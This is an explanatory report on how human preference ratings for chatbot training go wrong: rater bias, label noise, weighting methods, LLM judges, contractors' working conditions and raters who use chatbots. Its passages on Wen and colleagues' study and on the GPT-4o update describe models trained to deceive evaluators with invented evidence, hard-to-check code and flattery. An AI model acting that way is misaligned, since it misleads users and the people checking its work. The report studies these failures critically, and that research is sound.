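Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis has three weaknesses here. If one group scores everything lower, including accuracy and clarity, matching on those scores hides the difference. The analysis also assumes that both groups understand the narrower questions in the same way. Finally, it can show that Group B uses "helpful" differently, but not what Group B means by it. Researchers have to ask raters what they mean, as Jafari and colleagues did when they learned that two psychiatrists had different rules for "boundaries".

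Most preference data can't support the analysis because they contain only one overall choice per pair, from one rater of unknown background. In DICES, raters answered many questions about the same conversations, but the questions are about safety, and each of the larger racial groups has only about two dozen people. PRISM participants scored helpfulness, factuality, fluency and other qualities separately, but each person scored a different conversation, and only for the model they had liked best, so most scores were high. A proper test for "helpful" would need several questions about a shared set of replies, answered by a few hundred people from each group.

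### Representative raters or one standard

One proposed remedy is to recruit raters who resemble the chatbot's users. The best argument for this is that many judgments have no expert answer. For example, nobody is qualified to decide for everyone whether a reply to a grieving person should mention faith, so the people who will receive these replies should have a say.

Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew small groups of PRISM participants, found each group's favorite model, and measured how much everyone else liked it. Among Americans, the models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. The models chosen by 100 white people suited the population slightly better on average than the representative group's choices, but suited non-white participants less well. When participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, it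 was their first choice only 45% of the time.

A representative pool doesn't help a minority if developers combine all the labels, because the majority's ratings still outweigh the minority's, as in the earlier example of two groups with different preferences. Some researchers therefore train models that predict each group's ratings separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that such a model beat the alternatives for every demographic group on a dataset of toxicity ratings. But it notes that individual preferences may matter more than demographics in some datasets. If most variation lies within groups, as in DICES, predictions of someone's ratings based on their race or age will often be wrong.

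Recruiting a representative pool is also hard, even for Meta. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software for Community Alignment that some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. All raters needed some English to follow the instructions, and Meta failed to balance education levels. The team eventually selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

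The alternative is to write one clear standard and train raters to apply it. This works best where a popular answer can be wrong. A representative sample of the public would probably be as easily impressed by a broken web link as Anthropic's raters were. A written standard can require raters to check the link, and anyone who objects to the standard can say which part they would change, which is much harder with an average of thousands of unexplained choices.

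DICES gives some support to this view. Safety specialists and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the specialists called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The raters may have missed dangers that the specialists recognized. But the specialists also wrote the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy that most raters didn't share.

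The two remedies suit different questions, and a rating of "helpful" involves both kinds. Trained raters can check whether a reply's facts are right and whether it did what the user asked. A broad sample of users can better judge whether it should have been warmer, shorter or more religious. Even with a factual standard, someone must decide how much a small error should count against an otherwise good reply. At OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022, small teams of researchers decided this.

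## Experiments that alter the replies or the labels

When raters miss an error in a confident reply, the tone may have misled them, or the error may have been hard to find. To separate these explanations, researchers can change only the tone and see whether the ratings change. They can also alter the labels, for example by reversing a quarter of them, and measure how much worse a chatbot performs when trained on the altered labels.

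### Confident and cautious replies

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 replies. The researchers checked about 60 replies in each style themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

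| Style of reply | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found errors in cautious replies three times as often as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors in authoritative replies twice as often as in cautious ones. A developer who relied on the crowd workers would have chosen the authoritative style, which was less accurate. The complexity of the replies made little difference to how many errors the crowd workers found.

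The researchers' figures are imprecise because each is based on about 15 errors or fewer. The crowd workers' shortfall was 17 points larger for authoritative replies than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. The table excludes refusals, but the remaining cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. This may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowd workers found more errors in them.

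Crowd workers had instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both replies and check each for seven kinds of error, so it isn't surprising that they judged the replies by tone instead of checking them.

A confident tone biases raters in the same direction, so a reward model can learn that bias, just as it can learn a preference for long replies. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and Command was not, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

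In another test, the researchers showed raters some replies that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these replies as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often than other replies, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This is better evidence of a halo effect than the correlated scores for movie conversations, because the researchers made the replies irrelevant themselves.

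### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make such a bias worse by training a model to give replies that exploit it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write programs.

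The reading task used either a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena or a specialized one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The programming task rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training, using 250 questions from each task. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

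| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialized reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of.

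Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the change. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. With the general reward model, individual evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after. If all wrong answers are equally convincing, a majority vote of five evaluators would have accepted about 44% before training and 84% after. Adding raters would have reduced these errors slightly before training but increased them afterwards, because the errors had become a shared bias.

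### A replication that reversed the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 482 tokens each. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

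They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic, because human raters often don't have time to check a long source. That fairly describes many raters, including Anthropic's raters who didn't click on web links. But the paper hadn't mentioned that the passage was missing, and a model that can't see the passage can learn little except how to persuade.

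The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software's truncation was less severe, affecting about a third of the problems, and nobody has shown that it caused the result. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence of what happens when neither the chatbot nor its reward depends on the facts, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training makes chatbots more misleading. In the corrected version, the model could earn more reward by being right. Neither study used a model close to a 2026 assistant.

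### Reversing labels on purpose

To measure how much label errors matter, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They then gave between 5% and 50% of pairs the wrong label and trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and to reply to conversations from Anthropic's data.

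They trained the chatbot with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model for training. They measured success by how often the large reward model scored the trained chatbot's reply above the original chatbot's.

Another 10 points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when under 30% of labels were wrong, and by 20 to 30 points when over 40% were wrong. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, as one would expect if random flips preserve the majority preference until they reach half of the labels. Training made the chatbot worse when 50% were wrong.

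Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also used a larger reward model in place of people, and reversed 25% of the labels. As a remedy, they tested combining the scores of five small reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting settings.

Suppose the five models all give reply A a score of 3, but give reply B scores of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1. B has the higher average, 3.2, but scores as far apart as 6 and 1 suggest that at least one model is badly wrong. Ranking the replies by their lowest score puts A ahead, 3 to 1. A third method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. If the penalty is half the variance, B drops to 1.7 and A stays at 3.

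In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, the combined models improved the true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were correct, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. In the second case, the true score still eventually fell with the plain average, as in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but the two cautious methods prevented this. In reinforcement learning, those methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot to prevent the fall. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the improvement.

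Comparing the five reward models can reveal their errors only where those errors differ. If most of the labels favor confident replies, all five models will probably learn to favor them, and none will give such a reply a low score.

### Artificial errors and human ones

Coste and colleagues chose 25% because human raters often disagree on about a quarter of pairs. But if all pairs are equally hard, two raters who disagree on 25% of them each depart from the majority on only about 15%. Two raters who each got 25% wrong would agree on only 62.5% of pairs, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers. The test was therefore harsher than intended for most datasets and about right for Anthropic's.

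Human raters also make more errors when two replies are close in quality, whereas random flips are equally likely to affect close and obvious choices. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested two more realistic kinds of error, which mostly affect replies with similar scores. When one of these was set to make 30% of the conversation labels wrong, pairs with scores 0.5 apart were mislabeled about 38% of the time, compared with about 6% for pairs with scores 3 apart.

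The kind of error made no significant difference to the trained chatbot. But dropping more than half of the pairs, those with the closest scores, improved the chatbot when errors clustered on close pairs, and not when they were random. Errors in human labels are probably more like the clustered kind, so dropping close pairs should help if developers can identify them. The experiment identified them from the large model's true scores, which developers working with human labels don't have.

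A stronger penalty for moving away from the original chatbot did not help in these experiments. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that DPO does need a very strong penalty when comparisons are unreliable, but that this penalty prevents the large changes that would improve the chatbot. The results may differ because the unreliable labels in that paper came from an imperfect judge rather than from artificial errors.

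Errors matter most for training when they favor a particular kind of reply, and none of these artificial errors does. The experiments also treated the large reward models' preferences as correct, though those models had learned from human choices. If human raters had taught them to overrate long replies, a chatbot that wrote too much would have scored well.

### Giving disputed labels less weight

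Like LaMDA's training, standard DPO ignores how close a vote was. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose *Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization*, which takes this into account. It works as follows:

1. Turn each rater's judgment into a vote for reply A, a vote for reply B, or a tie.
2. Estimate the true preference for each pair from the votes.
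3. For each rater, estimate how often they vote A, B or tie when the truth is A, B or a tie. This gives a table with nine entries.
4. Use these tables to re-estimate the truth for each pair, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.
5. Average each rater's rate of correct votes over the three possible truths to get a reliability score.
6. Drop every pair whose most likely truth is a tie.
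7. Weight the remaining pairs by how strongly the reliable raters agree, and train the chatbot on them.

The weight in the last step is

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

H is the *entropy* of the vote, calculated by leaving out ties and counting reliable raters more. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote splits evenly. The function tanh flattens large values. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one vote gets 0.59 and an even split gets 0.50. An evenly split pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

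Dropping ties changes the data more. In MultiPref, simple averaging left 12% of pairs tied, and the new method left 29% tied. The researchers trained two small models on the helpfulness labels, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SimPO. The table gives the models' win rates against replies from older GPT-4 models.

| Model and training method | AlpacaEval, standard | AlpacaEval, reliability-guided | Arena-Hard, standard | Arena-Hard, reliability-guided |
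|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IPO | 54.6% | 55.8% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SimPO | 73.1% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 85.2% |

(The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.)

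Most of the gains are small, and they seem to come mainly from choosing labels and dropping ties. For Llama 3 with DPO, the method without weights still scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval, while weights without the reliability estimates scored 35.8%, about the same as standard training. Using 1 − H as the weight, which gives an evenly split pair zero weight, scored 35.5%, no better than standard training. Lower weights also weaken training as a whole, which confounds this test, but the result doesn't support ignoring disputed pairs altogether.

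Changing how steeply the weight rose with agreement moved the AlpacaEval score between 36.1% and 39.1%, with no clear pattern. This 3-point range is about as large as the method's gain with DPO, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used a label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. Their method still helped, most of all with SimPO. They argue that the positions capture real differences in how people rated, but the method may also help for reasons that have little to do with knowing which raters are reliable.

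*RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method that gives each rater a single reliability value and updates it in a similar loop. With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral 7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. It also gave low reliability values to a sizable minority of the 227 raters. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the raters with the lowest values had mostly judged very few pairs, so a low value may often reflect too little data.

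AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model to pick the better reply, so people judged none of these improvements. The results show that the model picked the trained chatbots' replies more often. It remains to be tested whether people, or the raters whose votes counted for less, would agree.

### What happens to the minority

An algorithm that uses the nine-entry table can reverse the votes of someone with unusual preferences, which is worse than ignoring them. Suppose Ruth's taste is the opposite of most people's. She votes for B in 80% of pairs where the majority prefers A and for A in the other 20%, and she does the reverse when the majority prefers B. The algorithm would then count her vote for B as evidence for A, multiplying the odds of A by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2).

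Few raters can be that contrary. More often, a rater will share the majority's taste on most questions but differ on a few, such as how to talk about religion. The algorithm keeps one table per rater for all topics, so those few disagreements would make that rater's votes count for less on every question.

Standard training isn't obviously better for minorities than Huang and colleagues' method. It trains the chatbot on the majority's choice at full strength, even when raters disagree about a pair. Huang and colleagues' method drops many of those disputed pairs, which leaves the chatbot closer to its original behavior. This could suit the minority better or worse, depending on what that behavior was.

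A clearer drawback is that the chatbot learns less about matters of taste. Huang and colleagues found that pairs with high weights tended to involve facts or logic, while those with low weights tended to involve creative writing or personal advice. They consider this a success because the disputed labels are inconsistent. But human opinions are also hardest to replace in creative writing and personal advice, where a program can't settle which reply is better the way it can check a calculation.

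### Models as raters

Language models are cheap and aren't affected by fatigue, so developers often use them as judges instead of people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide when this is justified. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the test compares the model's labels with theirs. The model passes, roughly, if its labels match the group's at least as well as a typical member's do, after an allowance for its lower cost.

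The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o, with four ways of prompting them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This is encouraging, but the standard is lenient, since there were up to 24 combinations to choose from. The models are now out of date, and newer ones might do better.

A judge can pass this test by sharing the raters' mistakes. Suppose each rater accepts a confident but wrong reply 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 68% of such replies. A judge that accepts all of them agrees with a rater 80% of the time, while one that catches every error agrees only 20% of the time, so the first judge would do better on these replies. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version that takes minority opinions into account and another that compares the model with a single expert, which would avoid this problem if the expert checks the facts.

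Replacing many raters with one model can also turn individual quirks into a shared bias. If one of forty contractors dislikes bullet points, only a small part of the data is affected, but a judge model with the same bias affects every label.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used generalizability theory to measure how much the choice of judge matters. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score, and judges' differing reactions to particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Across Messing's applications, the judge was most often the largest source of variance, although the questions mattered most in a multiple-choice test that needed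 no judge.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove this error, as with Brennan's essay prompts. In simulations, Messing compared chatbots using one judge and one prompt, and checked whether a 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval contained that average only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

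Using several judges improves agreement with human voters. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a single judge scoring each reply from 1 to 5 picked the same winner as the human voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging the scores from three judges and five prompts raised this to 72.5%. When the judges chose between the replies directly, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Messing points out that this method measures the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. Agreement with Arena voters doesn't establish accuracy either, because a confident tone may impress voters as easily as it did Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. Three judges that learned from human preferences could share that weakness, and averaging their marks would preserve it. A direct test would give the judges authoritative and cautious versions of the same replies and compare their marks with verified facts.

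## Evidence from deployed assistants and the people who rate them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

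In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail about the training a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

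A fairly small change in weights can make a flattering reply outscore a candid one. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid reply 1 point higher, while users' clicks favor the flattering reply by 2 points. The candid reply wins by 0.1 if clicks count for 30% of the total (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2), but loses by 0.2 if they count for 40%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

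Clicks from users have an advantage over paid ratings because the person clicking usually wrote the request and doesn't have to guess what it meant. But users may not know whether the answer is right, and someone who asks if their business plan is any good may be hoping for a yes. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which seems plausible. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people click it both when an answer helps them and when it agrees with them.

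Users also choose whether to rate a reply. If 3% of users give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and 1% give it a thumbs-down, its approval rate is 75%, although the other 96% expressed no opinion. OpenAI doesn't report in its accounts what share of users rate replies, or how those users differ from the rest.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices between replies, and patterns of use. The results were positive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, were worried about the model's tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because the user results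 were positive.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of click that training had just rewarded. LaMDA's evaluation had a similar weakness because it used the same questions as the training labels.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model. So user feedback contributed to both the mistake and its discovery. OpenAI doesn't say what the later feedback consisted of, but unlike a click, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with a reply.

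Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try releases early and comment directly. According to the first account, the company would also weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help if people come to dislike flattery over time, but some may stay satisfied with it.

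The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can win users' approval and still behave in a way its developer considers harmful. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI shipped the other changes at the same time. To find out, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without the reward based on that data, and it has published no such comparison.

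It is slightly unclear how new the thumbs data was. The first account describes it as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says the update introduced it as an additional reward. The data may have played some other part in training before the update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought the update was the first to use the data as an additional reward and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. The risk seems real, but a single episode with several causes can't show that OpenAI should never have used the data.

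### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes, which developers can also use for training. Nobody pays these voters or checks their work, so some will vote carelessly and a few may want a particular chatbot to win.

As with training labels, random votes do less damage than biased ones. Suppose a chatbot would win 45% of careful votes against a rival. If a tenth of visitors vote at random, it wins 45.5% (0.9 × 45% + 5%) and still ranks below the rival. If that tenth always vote for it, it wins 50.5% (0.9 × 45% + 10%) and overtakes the rival.

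Far fewer loyal votes can change the ranking when two chatbots are close. With about 26,000 votes per chatbot, as in the data Sun and colleagues described, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Around 520 loyal votes, or 2% of the total, would raise an average chatbot's win rate from 50% to 51%. That is more than three standard errors, so the ranking would be wrong even though it looked statistically secure.

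Voters who like long or heavily formatted replies have a similar effect without meaning to. An operator can estimate that effect by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = r_A − r_B + b × (length of A − length of B)

P is the probability that A wins, and *b* is how much voters favor extra length. Terms for headings and lists work the same way. If A wins 60% of votes, the left-hand side is 0.41. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would win only about 53% of votes at equal length.

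The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, though, because votes alone can't show which part of the taste for length is a bias.

### Fifteen minutes per task

Paid raters work under rules and deadlines that published datasets rarely describe. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal for the Guardian. Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate replies from Google's Gemini chatbot and the summaries in Google's search results.

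One rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 about six months after she started. Within the limit, she had to read, fact-check and rate replies of roughly 500 words, sometimes more. If a task contained two such replies, reading them at an ordinary pace would take about four minutes, leaving about 11 minutes for checking and rating instead of 26. Raters with less time won't necessarily disagree more, since they may all miss the same subtle errors.

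Raters also had to judge subjects they didn't know. In December 2024, Google stopped letting Gemini's raters skip prompts outside their expertise. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater said he had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, although he had no knowledge of either. Unless the note stays with the rating through training or evaluation, people using the rating can't tell a guess from an informed judgment.

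Another worker said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Rachael Sawyer, a rater in Texas, said, for example, that the model could never use a racial slur until early 2025, but after that it could repeat one that the user had written. Google told the Guardian that its policies on hate speech had not changed, though it had added an exception in December 2024 for content whose public benefit outweighs the harm.

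A change in guidelines can affect labels in the same way as drift in a rater's own standard. Suppose raters labeled replies that repeat a user's slur as unsafe before a change and safe after it, with half the labels coming from each period. A reward model trained without the dates would learn to treat such replies as borderline, although neither set of guidelines classified them that way.

When two GlobalLogic raters gave different ratings, they sometimes had to meet to settle the difference. One worker told the Guardian that the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, a sociologist, told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

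Meetings where raters discuss their disagreements can make agreement figures meaningless. Suppose a single rater's judgment has a reliability of 0.42, as for sensibleness in the Meena study. The average of two independent raters would have a reliability of 0.59. If one of the two wins every dispute, their final ratings agree 100% of the time, but the average is only the winner's opinion, with a reliability of 0.42. Discussion can also correct mistakes, so it's worth having, but the developer should calculate agreement from the ratings people gave before it.

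Google said that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, they aren't training labels like InstructGPT's rankings. They could still affect which version of a model Google releases, and the A/B test of GPT-4o shows how much that choice can matter.

### Unclear standards

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers more employers, with respondents from 28 companies. For the report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

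Only 14% of the workers surveyed said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Only 15% found their training highly effective. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said that someone without expertise in the worker's field had marked down their answers in it, and that managers preferred more output to a proper appeal.

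About 69% of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, another contractor, gave the example of having five minutes to decide whether a video that might last three hours broke the rules. A worker who took ten minutes would be paid for only five.

According to the report's summary, 87% of workers regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, 20% reported getting such tasks several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37% at least once a month, so "regularly" is a loose description.

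The researchers recruited people through social media and worker networks, and workers with a grievance are probably more likely to fill in a union's questionnaire. Some respondents moderated content or rated search results and may never have judged a chatbot. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problems are beyond these 160 people, and neither can the Guardian's ten interviews. The survey and interviews are more useful for showing how a label can go wrong before it reaches a dataset.

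### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some raters have a chatbot do the work for them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules Cox quotes ban reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches.

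Benja (2026), in the Albanian-language article *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, summarizes a New Scientist investigation that found many people hired to train AI were using chatbots to do the work. A forum user, Infrapink, posted similar accounts from two workers under assumed names. "Alice" said she tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and that only careless users get caught. "Bob" used AI for training tasks at Outlier, then was promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same.

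None of these sources can show how common the practice is. The only estimate among such reports is old. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* describes a study in which a Swiss university hired 44 crowd workers and estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of the work. The task was writing, which takes far longer than choosing between two replies, so the workers had more temptation to use AI.

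Cheating is also harder to detect in ratings than in writing. OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive words, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs may appear in a written critique but not in a click that chooses one reply over another, and a cheat can avoid the third by waiting before clicking.

Undisclosed AI use can make raters agree more while making their combined judgment worse. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two replies 70% of the time. Then 40% of them start copying the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume the chatbot always gives the same answer about a pair and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the raters who still judge for themselves.

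| | Nobody copies | 40% copy the same chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 58% | 65% |
| One rater is right | 70% | 70% |
| A majority of 25 is right | 98% | 76% |

The individual labels are as accurate as before, and raters agree more often. But errors that used to be random are now shared. When the chatbot is wrong, 40% of the raters make the same mistake, and the others are rarely numerous or accurate enough to outvote them.

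Quality checks based on agreement between raters would make this worse. In the example, a rater who copies the chatbot agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 75% of the time, while an honest rater does so only 58% of the time. A developer who dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss people who did their own work.

A chatbot could also be better than the raters it replaces, especially at checking facts in a subject they don't know, so individual labels might improve. But the developer would still be paying for human opinions and getting a model's. On questions of taste, such as how warm a reply should be, the developer hired people specifically for their opinions.

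A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who always picks the worst reply reverses their labels, which does more harm per label than choosing at random. But their errors don't favor any particular style, so honest labels can outnumber them if few people do this. They would also be easier to catch than a copier, because they would disagree with nearly everyone on the easy pairs.

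### Who supplies the judgments in 2026

Leading developers still pay people to rate conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of contractors who work with real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's request, summarize what they think the user wants, and rate and critique a set of replies, checking, among other things, that the replies aren't too sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, which fits the statements about crowd workers in its Claude Opus 5 system card.

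Having raters write down the user's intent is a sensible addition because, when two raters disagree about a reply, the developer can see whether they understood the request differently. Raters still have to guess the intent, since they don't know the user. The guide quoted by Cox also defines an excellent reply as one that understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Two raters who fully accept this definition can still disagree about how much warmth is appropriate.

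A growing part of the work is writing standards instead of giving opinions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who took work through Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people invented requests, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

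凤凰网 explains this as an attempt to copy what had worked in programming, where automatic checks let a model learn by trial and error. No similar checks exist for advertising copy or financial analysis, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict criteria for good work. According to the article, OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers of Mercor, which says that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026) describes a related project in which contractors from fields such as agriculture and aviation wrote tasks that resembled their real jobs.

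Written criteria, or rubrics, let a model score any number of new replies without asking a person each time. But they can also apply one professional's opinion to every reply. If a copywriter thinks every advertisement should end by telling the reader to buy, and puts that in the rubric, every reply that ends differently loses points. Five people rating the replies might have disagreed about that, but with a rubric, the disagreement comes out only if someone reviews the criteria.

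Older kinds of rating continue alongside rubric work. Katya's rubric project ended within days, and Mercor offered her another project. She did not know of OpenAI canceling or pausing any work, because managers referred only to "the client". In the new project, she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users on whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practicing their English. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, training started 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

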